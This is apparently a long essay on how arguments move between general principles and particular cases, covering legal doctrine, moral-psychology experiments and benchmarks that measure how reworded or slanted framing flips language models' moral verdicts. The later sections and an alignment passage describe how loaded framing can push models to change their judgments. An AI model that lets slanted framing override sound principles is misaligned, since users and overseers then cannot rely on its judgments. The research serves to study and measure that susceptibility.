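The legal scholar Reva Siegel goes further. In *The Levels-of-Generality Game* (2024), she argues that judges' claims about the level of generality at which they read history do more to hide their value judgments than to restrain them. In *Dobbs* (2022), the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion partly because, by its count, 28 of 37 states had banned abortion in 1868. In *Bruen*, decided the same year, it told judges to strike down gun laws that didn't fit the country's historical tradition of regulation. A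 lower court then relied on *Bruen* to strike down a law disarming people under domestic-violence restraining orders. In *Rahimi* (2024), eight justices reversed that decision. Siegel says they did so by moving up a level of generality, from the particular gun laws of the past to the principles behind them.

*Rahimi* alone doesn't prove the charge. Judges who restate their rule more generally because they find it would give guns back to violent partners are doing what Rawls recommended. It would be a trick if they used principles in this case and went back to demanding a close historical match whenever they disliked a gun law. Siegel suspects something like this, because conservative justices in the majority wrote separately to resist the turn to principle they had just approved. Her suspicion is reasonable, but checking it requires looking at how the same justices describe history in later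 gun cases.

### Three tests of a fair shift

If no neutral rule determines the right level of abstraction, choosing an unusual one isn't unfair in itself. Tribe and Dorf still think judges can do better than choose whatever level suits them, by paying attention to the reasons for earlier decisions. Their advice and an old idea about neutral principles suggest three questions a listener can ask about any argument that moves between principle and case.

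**Does the feature that makes the category bad occur in this case?** Tribe and Dorf imagine a law class sorting the facts of the 1965 contraception case into essential and inessential ones. Nearly everyone would call the race of the parties inessential and the intimacy of the act essential. A listener can sort the facts about Dana in the same way. Betrayal is usually bad because someone breaks a promise and exploits another person's trust for gain. Dana broke a promise but gained nothing, so the accusation of betrayal still applies, though less strongly. The examples of the clerk and the injured child both fail this test, because Dana exposed nobody's illness and acted too late to prevent the crash that hurt the child, though the same fault might have hurt someone else.

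The question also applies to praise. Protecting the public is good because it removes a danger, and the recall did that. But this doesn't show whether Dana needed to break her promise to bring about the recall.

This is the remedy for the noncentral fallacy, and it fails when people disagree about what makes the category bad. A critic who thinks betrayal is wrong because it breaks a promise will think that what Dana did has everything that makes betrayal wrong. The law class would disagree in the same way about the contraception case, since some students would think it essential that nobody had yet conceived a child and others wouldn't. Even when everyone agrees that the bad feature is present, they still have to decide how much it weighs against the falsified tests.

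**Does the speaker keep the same level of abstraction throughout the argument?** Tribe and Dorf want judges to work out what concerned the Court in earlier cases, choose a level that describes those concerns, and only then ask whether the new claim fits. A judge who looks at the new claim first can adjust the description to get the answer they want. In Dana's case, the critic shouldn't set "loyalty" against "one memo about one set of brakes", because that describes his own side's concern as a great principle and the other side's as a detail. The defender makes the same mistake when he sets "human life" against "some paperwork". Either of them can fairly compare loyalty with public safety, or a broken secrecy agreement with the exposure of falsified brake tests.

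If we applied this test strictly, we would condemn honest people who change their principle because they learned something, as the defender did from the clerk. Someone who does this should announce the change and accept what the new principle implies about people they have already praised or blamed. Otherwise they may be moving toward a motte-and-bailey. The test also misses a speaker who starts at a slanted level of abstraction and stays there, as White arguably did in *Bowers*. Because a description can be broad in one respect and narrow in another, two people may sincerely disagree about whether the level has changed.

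**Does the speaker pass the swap test?** A speaker passes if they would accept the same principle in a matched case where it favours the other side. In 1959, the legal scholar Herbert Wechsler proposed a similar standard for judges, arguing that they should decide cases on general and neutral grounds that reach beyond the case at hand. Blackmun used a version of the test in *Bowers*. He suggested that if the majority's way of describing rights was correct, an earlier decision protecting people from wiretaps had been about a fundamental right to place bets from a telephone booth. Tribe and Dorf think he overstated this a little, since the wiretap case concerned how the government had found out about the bets, not whether people may place them. Their objection shows how hard it is to find a matching case.

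For Dana's critic, the matched case might involve an employee of a campaign group he dislikes, who breaks a similar promise to show a journalist that the group is hiding a danger to its volunteers. If he calls that employee brave, his objection to Dana isn't really about betrayal. For Dana's defender, it might involve an engineer who leaks a memo about a real danger in a product made by a company the defender admires. The promise, the danger and the other ways of raising the alarm should be the same as in Dana's case, so that only the side that benefits changes.

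The swap test fails most simply when the speaker gives up nothing by accepting the principle. Scalia once wrote that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection makes a majority accept for itself whatever it imposes on others. Tribe and Dorf answer that a law against flag-burning applies to everyone, but the people who vote for it give up nothing because they never intended to burn a flag. Similarly, a car executive could accept that every employee everywhere must keep every secret, because he never expects to be the one who finds the memo. The swap has to put something he cares about at risk, for instance by making his own child a passenger in a car with bad brakes.

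The test shows only whether a speaker is consistent. Critics of reflective equilibrium imagine a fanatic who sincerely believes that people ought to kill at random, and such a person might pass by accepting the principle even when the victim is a friend. A speaker who fails the test may still be right. A critic who excuses leaks by his own side is a hypocrite, but Dana may still have done wrong.

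So none of the tests can decide whether Dana was right, and a speaker who fails one may only owe the listener an explanation. After applying them, Dana's critic can still point to a broken promise and an unanswered question about regulators, and her defender can point to a hidden danger and a recall. These details are a much better basis for judgment than the words "betrayal" and "protection".

### Principles and cases in AI alignment

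Researchers who try to make AI systems follow human values face a similar choice between principles and cases, and some have turned to legal theory for help. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a language model to a judge and its training data to precedent. When several answers fit the data equally well, choosing between them requires something beyond the data, and Caputo discusses two methods. In Constitutional AI, developed by Anthropic, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. Caputo compares this to Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should look for the principles that make the best sense of past law. In case-based alignment, a model works from a collection of decided examples, which Caputo compares to Cass Sunstein's view that lawyers reason mainly by analogy.

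Both approaches face the problem of levels. A model that works from principles has to decide whether Dana's case falls under confidentiality or the prevention of harm, while one that works from examples has to decide whether she is more like the engineer who sold brake designs to a rival or the nurse who exposed the hospital. A user who calls her act a betrayal may influence either decision.

Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that Constitutional AI already resembles Rawls's method but lacks an important part of it. Training uses principles written by people to correct the model's answers, but it doesn't revise those principles in response to hard cases. Developers can rewrite them for a later model, but that depends on someone noticing that a principle is flawed. Caputo and Brophy both argue by comparison, and neither measured whether training on principles,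 on cases or on both makes a model harder to sway by moving between principle and case. If a model could revise its principles in response to cases, a user with a well-chosen case, such as the clerk's, might talk it out of a good principle.

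## Do people judge the same matter differently in the abstract and in the concrete?

Dana's critic talks about betrayal and her defender talks about an injured child because both assume that listeners will judge her differently depending on how generally someone describes what she did. Experiments partly support this assumption. People sometimes answer a general question one way and a particular instance of it the other way, even though both answers can't be right. But most of these experiments gave each participant only one version, so they didn't test what happens when a speaker leads a listener from one to the other. The two versions also tended to differ in more than generality.

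### A murderer in a determined universe

The best-known experiment is about free will. Determinism is the view that everything that happens, including every human decision, follows inevitably from what happened before. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could be morally responsible if it were true. Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, put the question to students at the University of Utah. They described a Universe A in which determinism is true, so when John chooses French fries for lunch, he had to choose them, given everything that came before. In Universe B, everything except human decisions is determined. More than 90 percent of the students thought our universe was more like B.

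Each student then answered one of two further questions. The abstract question was whether a person in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86 percent of the students who got it said no. The concrete question was about Bill, a man in Universe A who decides to kill his wife and three children so he can be with his secretary. He sets up a device in the basement that burns the house down while he is away on a business trip. In this group, 72 percent said that Bill was fully morally responsible. The two majority answers conflict, because if nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible, Bill can't be either.

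To check whether the longer story had made people forget which universe Bill lived in, Nichols and Knobe tried a single sentence in which Bill stabs his family to death to be with his secretary. Half the students said he could be fully responsible, fewer than the 72 percent who said he was after the longer story, but far more than the 14 percent who had said this was possible in the abstract. The drop from 72 percent is a little surprising, because "could be responsible" is a weaker claim than "is responsible" and should have been easier to accept. The basement device and business trip in the longer story may have raised the figure by showing planning or giving people more to picture.

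These experiments were small, with between 41 and 45 people in each comparison for which Nichols and Knobe give numbers. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026) caution in *Experimental Philosophy* that the sample sizes and statistical reporting of some early studies in this field fall short of current standards. At least the abstract half of the result seems secure. Joshua Knobe wrote on The Experimental Philosophy Blog in 2025 that the overwhelming majority of people answer no to the general question.

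In an argument, listeners hear both the principle and the case. Nichols and Knobe explained to 19 people that the two conflicted and asked which judgment they would keep. Ten kept the principle that nobody in Universe A can be responsible, and nine kept the verdict that Bill is. The sample is too small to prove much, but it gives a speaker no reason to expect that a shocking case will make listeners give up a principle once they see the conflict.

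### Fair pay and anonymous punishment

*Fairness Reasoning in the Abstract and the Concrete*, by Giberson, discusses a similar conflict about fairness that the philosophers Chris Freiman and Shaun Nichols found. They asked some participants whether it is fair that people with genetic advantages make more money than others solely because of those advantages. Other participants read about Amy and Beth, who both want to be professional jazz singers and practise equally hard. Beth has the better voice because of her genes, so she attracts bigger audiences and earns more. Participants who got the general question said that such earnings were unfair, while those who read about the singers said that Beth's were fair.

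Giberson thinks the story changes what people consider. The general question mentions only a lucky gene and some extra money, and nobody earns money by being lucky. In Beth's case, people can compare the money with her singing, and a better performance can merit better pay. He guesses, plausibly, that far fewer people would call the extra money fair if they read about Beth but then had to judge "those genetically-advantaged people" instead of her. If he is right, the general question leaves out what decides the matter for most people, much as "betrayal" leaves out the falsified brake tests, so it isn't a neutral summary of the particular one.

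The psychologists Deborah Small and George Loewenstein changed much less between their two versions. Mandelbaum and Ripley (2012) describe the experiment in *Explaining the Abstract/Concrete Paradoxes in Moral Psychology*. Participants in groups of ten each received a small sum, which they could keep or give up. If they gave it up, the other nine each got some extra money. Those who had given theirs up could then pay to punish one player who hadn't, and a numbered slip determined which one. Some chose the penalty before drawing the slip and others afterwards. They learned nothing about the person from the number, but those who had already drawn it chose harsher penalties. According to Nichols and Knobe, they also felt more anger and blame.

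Both groups punished the same offence, so the result is about having a definite target, not the level of description. It suggests that people might be harsher on Dana than on "whichever employee leaked the memo", even if they knew nothing else about her.

### Does emotion explain the difference?

Nichols and Knobe suspected that Bill's crime upset people too much for them to apply their own theory of responsibility. They tested this by comparing a case in which Bill stalks and rapes a stranger with one in which Mark cheats on his taxes. Each man has done the same thing many times before. When the men lived in Universe A, 64 percent of participants said that the rapist could be fully responsible, but only 23 percent said so of the tax cheat. In Universe B the figures were 95 and 89 percent, so people were quite willing to blame a tax cheat whose choices were not determined.

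A particular case may not be enough to change a verdict, since people judged Mark, the tax cheat, almost as they had answered the general question. Mandelbaum and Ripley report a similar finding by Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran, who invented a deterministic world called Erta and asked whether its inhabitants were responsible for their decisions. Responsibility ratings rose when an Ertan named Smit killed his wife to marry his lover. When Smit instead gave a large sum to an orphanage, the ratings were not significantly higher than those for Ertans in general. The open-science group FORRT lists this study, published in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Mechanism*, as successfully replicated, but does not specify which comparisons held up.

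Even if emotion explains the difference, it may not be a source of error. Nichols and Knobe lean towards the view that emotion distorts people's judgment, but they also consider that people may normally recognize responsibility partly through their feelings. That would make sense of the bizarre answers some people with emotional deficits give to moral questions. A speaker who brings up a murder is exploiting a weakness if emotion distorts judgment. But if feelings help people recognize responsibility, the murder may be a counterexample that shows listeners their theory was wrong, and reflective equilibrium depends on counterexamples of this kind.

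In *Judgments about moral responsibility and determinism in patients with behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia*, Cova, Bertoux and colleagues (2012) presented Bill's case to ten people with a dementia that blunts emotion, eight with Alzheimer's disease and eight healthy people. If people blamed Bill because of strong feelings, the patients with blunted emotions should have blamed him much less. On a seven-point scale of blameworthiness, they gave him 6.3 on average, against 7.0 in each of the other groups, and none of them rated him below the midpoint. In a second story, a supercomputer predicts a bank robbery 20 years before the robber is born. The patients with blunted emotions judged the robber slightly more severely overall than the healthy participants did, at 6.1 against 5.8.

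Mandelbaum and Ripley call this a serious challenge to the emotional explanation, and say that the patients answered Nichols and Knobe's questions just as healthy people do. The experiment doesn't support so broad a claim, because the patients were never asked the abstract question or the one about the tax cheat. It therefore can't show whether the gap between abstract and concrete was smaller for them, but it does show that people with blunted emotions can still hold a murderer responsible in such a universe. Feltz and Cova (2014), in *Moral responsibility and free will*, later combined the available studies and concluded that people's beliefs in free will are largely unaffected by emotional reactions. Emotion may well account for some of the difference between people's answers about Bill and their answers to the general question, but probably not most of it.

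While preparing their materials, Cova and colleagues also ran a small test that was closer to a real argument. They gave 20 people in Paris both the murderer's case and the tax cheat's, in one order or the other. The tax cheat scored 3.8 out of 7 for responsibility, blame and punishment when he came first, but 5.3 when he came after the murderer. The murderer scored 6.2 when he came first and 5.1 when he came second. Neither difference was statistically significant with so few people, and earlier research had found no effect of order. If the pattern is real, though, a critic could make listeners judge Dana more harshly by first telling them about somebody much worse.

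People may also misunderstand the general question. Nahmias and Murray, whose explanation Cova and colleagues prefer, asked participants whether the decisions, wants and beliefs of someone in Universe A had any effect on what that person did. Participants who denied responsibility were much more likely to think there was no effect. Determinism doesn't imply this, since a decision can cause an action even when something earlier caused the decision. Participants who read about Bill made this mistake less often than those who got the general question.

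In his post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Knobe answers that these replies show what people really believe about human action. People think a computer's output in a determined universe would still depend on its data and code. They also think a person there could give in to a craving for ice cream but could not resist one. Whoever is right, people who are asked the general question seem to imagine a stranger universe than people who read about Bill. If so, the two groups disagree less than the percentages suggest, because they aren't judging quite the same thing.

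### Two ways of thinking, or one belief about broken norms?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who named these conflicts abstract/concrete paradoxes, thinks people use different mental systems for abstract and concrete questions. Psychologists distinguish memory for facts, which people store rather like sentences, from memory for episodes they have lived through. On his theory, a general question makes people consult stored rules, such as "if an action is determined, the agent is not responsible for it", while a particular case makes them think in episodes, so the rules influence them less.

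He supported this with a pilot study unrelated to crime. Some people had to say whether a person could know that a claim is correct without being able to give any good reason to believe it. Others had to say whether they could know that the woman they believe to be their mother really is their mother, if they couldn't give any good reason to believe it. More people said yes about their mothers. Mandelbaum and Ripley reply that the question about mothers is personal and rather alarming, so emotion could still be involved. They expect the difference to disappear if the question is about something dull, like whether an object is a chair.

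Their other objection is that the theory doesn't explain why a concrete description should make people assign more responsibility rather than less. They compare a person described only as a murderer with a woman who butters her bread in the hallway, at midday, with a paring knife, slowly and deliberately, while salivating slightly. The second description is far more concrete, but it would be absurd to hold her more responsible than the murderer, because detail alone doesn't create blame unless something has gone wrong. Mandelbaum and Ripley didn't test this comparison on participants, though there was little need to.

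The example doesn't show that detail is harmless once something has gone wrong. "Dana slid the creased memo across a café table" would describe an innocent act if the memo were a lunch menu. Because the memo was confidential, the same detail might make her seem more furtive.

Mandelbaum and Ripley's own explanation is that people unconsciously believe some agent is responsible whenever someone or something breaks a norm, a belief they call NBAR ("Norm Broken, Agent Responsible"). In the abstract question about Universe A, nobody has done anything wrong, so people can follow their view that determinism rules out responsibility. In Bill's case, they would have to believe both that he isn't responsible and that somebody must be. Holding conflicting beliefs causes discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, and people relieve it by dropping the belief they hold less firmly. Here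 they drop their view about determinism, because hardly anyone uses a theory of determinism in daily life. NBAR would also explain why people accuse a car of hating them when it won't start but seldom credit it with good will when it does.

The tax cheat case also counts against this attractive idea. Mark broke a norm, and 77 percent of participants still excused him. Mandelbaum and Ripley answer that rape is worse and more emotionally charged, so it creates more dissonance. That is plausible, but it relies on emotion, which their theory was supposed to make less important. They also write that in every known case of this kind, people judged the concrete version more harshly. This overlooks the singers case, in which Beth broke no norm and people were more accepting of the concrete version.

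Some of the experiments don't really compare two descriptions of the same matter. In one that Mandelbaum and Ripley ran with Felipe De Brigard, participants rated how responsible a man named Dennis was for behaviour caused by a neurological condition. Some learned only that the condition made him "behave in certain ways", while others learned that it had made him rape women. The second group held him more responsible, but the first group had no reason to think he had done anything wrong.

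Shane Reuter argued in a master's thesis, *The Abstract/Concrete Paradox in Moral Psychology* (2012), that researchers had been studying several distinct phenomena under one name and that the intuitions only appear to conflict. The first claim seems right, because a terrible crime, a definite target and a fact that the general question left out can each change a verdict, and no single explanation covers all three. The second is harder to accept for Universe A, since most people who saw both their answers side by side would have had to give one up.

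### Distance and mindset

According to construal-level theory, people think more abstractly about distant things, and this should affect their moral judgments. Tal Eyal, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope reported in 2008 that people judged wrongs more harshly, and good deeds more favourably, when the acts were psychologically distant. *The effects of psychological distance on spontaneous justice inferences* describes one of their examples, cleaning the house with an old Israeli flag. Participants who imagined this happening at a distant time tended to describe it as desecrating a national symbol rather than as cutting a flag into rags. Presumably they judged it by the principle it violated and paid less attention to the circumstances.

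Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, found the opposite. In four experiments, they put people into an abstract or a concrete frame of mind before asking for moral judgments, and the concrete frame of mind made the judgments more extreme. Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, tried to resolve the disagreement with four larger studies. They found no systematic effect of distance in time. Their results for social distance agreed with those of Eyal and her colleagues, but their results for frame of mind agreed with Gong and Medin's.

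In their reply, *Thinking of why a transgression occurred may draw attention to extenuating circumstances*, Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2014) accepted that distance in time had no consistent effect. Experimenters often create an abstract frame of mind by having people think about why someone does things, and a concrete one by having them think about how. Eyal and colleagues explained the other results by suggesting that people who think about why a person did something wrong may think of an excuse.

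This distinction is useful in Dana's case. "Why did she do it?" and "What kind of act was it?" both lead from the memo and the café table to something more general, but the first leads to the falsified brake tests and the second to betrayal, so they favour opposite sides. A theory that counts both as "more abstract" can't predict which way a listener will move. Studies of near and distant wrongs are weak evidence about what happens when a speaker changes the level of description, because the experiments in 78 laboratories found that distance hardly changes how abstractly people think.

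### One victim or many

When Dana's defender says "Think of the child hurt when the brakes failed", he is counting on the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to help one known person more readily than many unknown ones. In the usual example, a fundraising experiment, people gave less when they read about a girl named Rokia and a boy named Moussa than when they read about Rokia alone. In related work, people gave less to a single victim when the appeal also included statistics.

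The evidence that people give more to an identified victim has become much weaker. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley found only a very small average effect. In 2023, Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated one of the best-known experiments, by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, with about a thousand people and found no sign that identifying the victim increased donations.

In *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026) showed 460 people one of three videos on hunger and displacement in Somalia, each about five and a half minutes long. One had photographs and stories of individuals, one had charts and statistics, and one had half of each. The viewers could then give away any part of a $2 bonus. Those who saw the stories gave $1.02 on average, those who saw the data gave $0.86, and those who saw the mixture gave $0.75. Only the difference between the stories and the mixture was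 statistically significant. This suggests that adding statistics to a story can make people less generous, but it doesn't show that stories raise more money than statistics alone.

Even a strong effect would be hard to apply to moral argument. A story about one hungry family is less general than a chart, but it is also more vivid, involves fewer people and makes them identifiable. The result with Rokia and Moussa concerns the number of children, not the level of description, since two children are no more abstract than one. Focusing on an individual can also reduce sympathy. Lee-Robbins and Adar mention research in which showing individuals with obesity, which the public often blames on the person, sometimes reduced support compared with a more general account of the problem. A defender who tells Dana's story in detail may therefore help her with some listeners and hurt her with others, depending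 on whether they already think she alone is to blame.

### Agreeing with the principle but not the application

In 1960, the political scientists James Prothro and Charles Grigg published a survey of voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida, that found a gap between people's principles and their judgments of specific cases. More than nine in ten agreed with general principles such as majority rule and the right of minorities to criticize majority decisions. The agreement disappeared when the questions became specific, for instance about whether a communist should be allowed to give a speech in their city. Most respondents thought only taxpayers should vote in a city referendum on projects paid for by taxes, which is hard to reconcile with giving every citizen an equal say.

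This is a different kind of gap from the one about Bill. A voter who believes in free speech but would silence a communist may be inconsistent, or may think that free speech matters but some dangers matter more. The general statement didn't specify how much the principle should count against anything else. People can approve of nearly any popular value when they don't have to give anything up for it, and they learn what they would give up only when they have to choose in a particular case.

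This lets a speaker win agreement easily by appealing to a popular principle. Dana's critic can ask, "Surely we all believe in keeping our promises?" and expect everyone to nod. Her defender can do the same with public safety. Neither will learn much about what listeners think of an engineer who had to choose between keeping a promise and protecting the public, though either may act as if the listeners' agreement had settled that question.

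### Concrete wording and truth

A concrete sentence might also persuade people by seeming more likely to be true. In 2010, Jochim Hansen and Michaela Wänke reported that people found trivia statements more believable when they were worded concretely than when the same content was worded abstractly. If this carried over to moral argument, a description of Dana's act in plain verbs might sound more factual than a general accusation, and listeners might trust the speaker more.

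The finding hasn't held up well. Emma Henderson and colleagues repeated the first experiment twice in 2019, with more than 450 people in total, and both times the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. The original statements were also about facts that few people would know, so readers had little to go on besides the wording. In Dana's case, both sides already accept what happened, so making a statement about it seem truer is of little use.

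### What a speaker could expect from each shift

Downward shifts have better support, but only for certain cases. The comparison between Bill and the general question suggests that a listener who accepts an excuse in principle may refuse it to somebody who has done something terrible. If Dana's defender says that people who act on conscience deserve leniency, the critic has some reason to expect that the example of the clerk who leaked patients' records will weaken listeners' sympathy for such people. Judging by the tax cheat case, a dull example would probably have much less effect. The case of the jazz singers suggests that a particular case can also make people more lenient when it contains a good reason that the general description left out. The falsified brake tests are a reason of that kind, so Dana's defender may do best to describe what was in the memo.

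For upward shifts, the survey by Prothro and Grigg is the most relevant evidence. It predicts that people will readily agree with the principle, not that they will judge the person more harshly or more leniently. The general question about Universe A made people more lenient because they applied a rule that excuses wrongdoers, but "Dana betrayed her employer's trust" prompts them to apply a rule that condemns her. Whether abstraction makes people harsher therefore depends on which principle the speaker has chosen.

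The findings on psychological distance, concrete wording and identified victims are too weak or too contested to predict anything about a moral argument. The preference for punishing a definite person is more plausible, but it is little evidence about the effect of wording, since a number on a slip of paper produced it. The most direct experiment would give people the facts of a case like Dana's, have a speaker move from the act to a principle or back, and compare their verdicts with those of people who heard the same facts at one level throughout. Among the studies on Universe A, two small tests came closest to this. In one, 19 people weighed the principle against the verdict on Bill. In the other, run in Paris, each participant judged a murderer and a tax cheat, one after the other.

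## Do language models change their judgments with the framing?

Language models change many of their moral judgments when someone rewords a case, and loaded words have a bigger effect than vivid ones. Researchers have also tested models with different narrators, added circumstances and opposing legal arguments. But none of these studies varied only how generally a single act, such as Dana's disclosure of the memo, was described. Their results show how easily a model's verdict changes, but are only indirect evidence about shifts between abstract and concrete framings.

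### Loaded, urgent and vivid wording

FRAGILE, a benchmark by Hwang and colleagues, does the most to separate different kinds of wording. Each of its 24,070 base cases describes a situation and offers two options. About two-thirds are conflicts between someone's roles, such as a duty at work and a promise to a friend. Another 6,725 come from US Supreme Court cases, 1,156 are moral dilemmas, and 453 are about which patient to treat first. Every case also appears with its options in reverse order, because models tend to favour an option for its position.

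Hwang and colleagues first recorded which option a model chose, taking the majority of ten answers. Other language models then rewrote the case to favour the option the first model had rejected. For value-laden redescription, the rewriting model found a value, such as security, that would make the rejected option look reasonable, and retold the situation so that this value seemed central, without naming it. For time horizon, it made the consequences of the rejected option sound immediate and those of the chosen option distant. For vividness, it turned the rejected option into an action scene and left the other unchanged.

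The flip rate is the percentage of cases in which the decision changed. Models sometimes reverse their decisions after trivial changes, so the flip rate means little on its own. Hwang and colleagues therefore also measured it for neutral paraphrases, which they made by translating each text into another language and back. The table gives flip rates, with the rate for paraphrases in brackets where they reported one.

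| Wording | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-laden | 39.9 (18.0) | 36.3 (21.4) | 47.2 (21.5) | 30.5 | 40.6 |
| Time horizon | 30.2 (23.3) | 23.0 (15.9) | 37.9 (19.8) | 18.8 | 31.5 |
| Vividness | 17.4 (18.5) | 8.6 (11.3) | 14.0 (14.0) | 7.3 | 15.8 |

In the three small models on the left, value-laden wording flipped 15 to 26 percentage points more decisions than paraphrase did. In the moral dilemmas alone, it flipped 33 to 43 percent of decisions, compared with 12 to 14 percent for paraphrase. The flips were not limited to cases that were nearly tied. In Mistral, value-laden wording both flipped the decision and greatly changed the split among the ten answers in 35 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent for paraphrase.

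The effect of time horizon came largely from the medical cases. Making one patient's needs sound immediate flipped 79 percent of Llama's triage decisions, though paraphrasing alone flipped 42 percent. In the moral dilemmas, similar wording flipped fewer decisions than paraphrasing did in two of the three models. This difference is roughly what one would hope for, because urgency is a good reason to treat a patient first but a much weaker reason in most other cases.

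These flip rates measure how often a model changes its first answer when someone deliberately slants the wording against that answer. Dana's critic would slant his wording the same way, so the rates are relevant to an argument between opponents. They would overstate the effect of a writer's accidental slant, which might equally well support the model's first answer.

The value-laden versions may also have changed some of the facts. In one example, which an automatic checker gave full marks, the original narrator knows that sacrificing someone's child would prevent a disaster that might end civilization. The rewritten version emphasizes security and calls the sacrifice "the one action that will prevent it". The original narrator never says that nothing else would work, and the new version leaves out the harm to the child's family. Someone could therefore reasonably judge the two versions differently.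 The checker's average score for keeping the facts was 4.4 out of 5 for value-laden versions and about 4.9 for the other two kinds, so some of the difference in effect between value-laden and vivid wording may come from altered facts.

### Larger models and models from commercial providers

The three models in the main tests are small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so Hwang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which are available only as a service. Value-laden wording again flipped the most decisions and vivid wording the fewest. GPT-4o-mini changed its decisions less often than Gemini on nearly every kind of case. But without paraphrase rates for these two models, we can't tell how much of GPT-4o-mini's 30.5 percent flip rate is a response to the slant and how much is ordinary variation. Both are also cheap, light versions of larger models, so their results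 are weak evidence of how the strongest systems would behave.

The one much larger model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, flipped 85 percent of its decisions under value-laden wording, 87 percent under time horizon and 86 percent under vividness. A model that picked between two options at random would flip about half the time, so something must have been systematically reversing the Llama's answers. A fault in how the experiment read or labelled the answers seems more likely than extreme sensitivity to every kind of framing, because vividness hardly affected any of the other models and some rows of that table add up to well over 100 percent. It would be unwise to infer from this result that larger models are easier to sway.

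### The narrator and the question

How someone tells a story can matter more than small changes in its wording. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 real quarrels from "Am I the Asshole?", an internet forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was at fault, both before and after editing the stories.

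Small edits, such as changing the weather or adding an irrelevant sentence, flipped 7.5 percent of verdicts, which is about how often the models contradicted themselves when given the same text again. Retelling the story in a plain first-person or third-person style flipped 24.3 percent, and third-person versions flipped the most. The retellings tended to produce more verdicts that everyone or no one was at fault.

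The narrator may not fully explain this. The retellings also removed the forum's own vocabulary and its usual closing question, and the models were very sensitive to how the researchers asked for a verdict. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 percent of verdicts on unedited stories, and moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5 percent. When the models got the story without a request to judge it, they mostly offered sympathy and advice, and the share of answers blaming the narrator fell from 38 to 9 percent. Models built to reason at length before answering were not much steadier. If Dana told her own story to a model, its judgment might depend more on whether she asked for a verdict or just for its thoughts than on whether anyone had used the word "betrayed".

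Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also added short remarks meant to persuade. In one story, the narrator questions a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. When the story ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three of the four blamed the narrator. Across all the stories, such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points, and a remark that other people had blamed the narrator raised it by 4.3 points. Other people's opinions are at least weak evidence about who was at fault, but the narrator's confidence provides very little.

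### Circumstances that might justify a different verdict

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed circumstances that many people think matter. They started with 302 dilemmas in which a person can break a moral rule to gain some benefit, for example by killing a gang leader to save hostages. Some changes spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, others described the victims' suffering, and others replaced strangers with someone close, so that the hostages became "your family". They put each version to 22 models 60 times, varying the form of the question and the order of the options.

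Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that normally kept to the rules shifted about as much as those that didn't, so a model's strictness in the plain version is a poor predictor of how much its judgment will shift. Sauter and Schirmer didn't test morally irrelevant additions, so some of each shift may be random variation from changing the prompt at all, but that alone would not push so many models in the same direction.

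In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, judgments moved by 12 points when the dilemma involved someone close, by about 10 when it described the suffering and by 8 when it made the benefits explicit. Most models responded most strongly to the benefits. This difference doesn't show that the models were wrong, because philosophers disagree about whether a person may do more to save their own family than to save strangers. Sauter and Schirmer leave open how sensitive a model should be to the framing.

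Sauter and Schirmer's descriptions of suffering, with details such as "terrified screams", changed the models' judgments, although vividness had almost no effect in FRAGILE. FRAGILE's vivid versions add detail about the action itself, as if Dana's defender described her sliding the memo across the table. Sauter and Schirmer's versions add detail about the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, which is closer to describing a child in a car with bad brakes. A model could treat detail about the harm as information about how bad it is.

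### Stated principles and judgments of cases

Other studies compare what a model endorses in general with what it chooses in particular cases. In 2024, José Luiz Nunes and colleagues asked whether language models are moral hypocrites. They gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 a questionnaire about which considerations matter morally and a set of short scenes in which someone does something wrong. The models were reasonably consistent within each, but the values they endorsed in the questionnaire conflicted with their judgments of the scenes. Their study comes closer than FRAGILE to varying how abstractly a moral question is described, although the questionnaire and the scenes also differ in many other ways.

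In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) extended the comparison to 56 values, 12 countries and 11 areas of life, such as health and religion. They asked models how far they agreed with a value, then had them choose between an action that expressed it and one that went against it. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, got an average alignment score of 0.56 out of 1, although its stated value and chosen action conflicted in only 15 percent of cases. The score is low because it mainly measures whether a model that rejects a value also rejects the matching action. It gives no credit for cases in which the model endorsed a value and then acted on it, which were probably the great majority.

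Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, tested ten of the leading models of 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The models filled in a standard 40-item questionnaire about values such as security, tradition and benevolence. They also answered 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, with each option expressing a different value. The correlation between the values a model reported and those its choices expressed averaged 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For 47 human participants it was 0.41, so the models were only a little less consistent than people.

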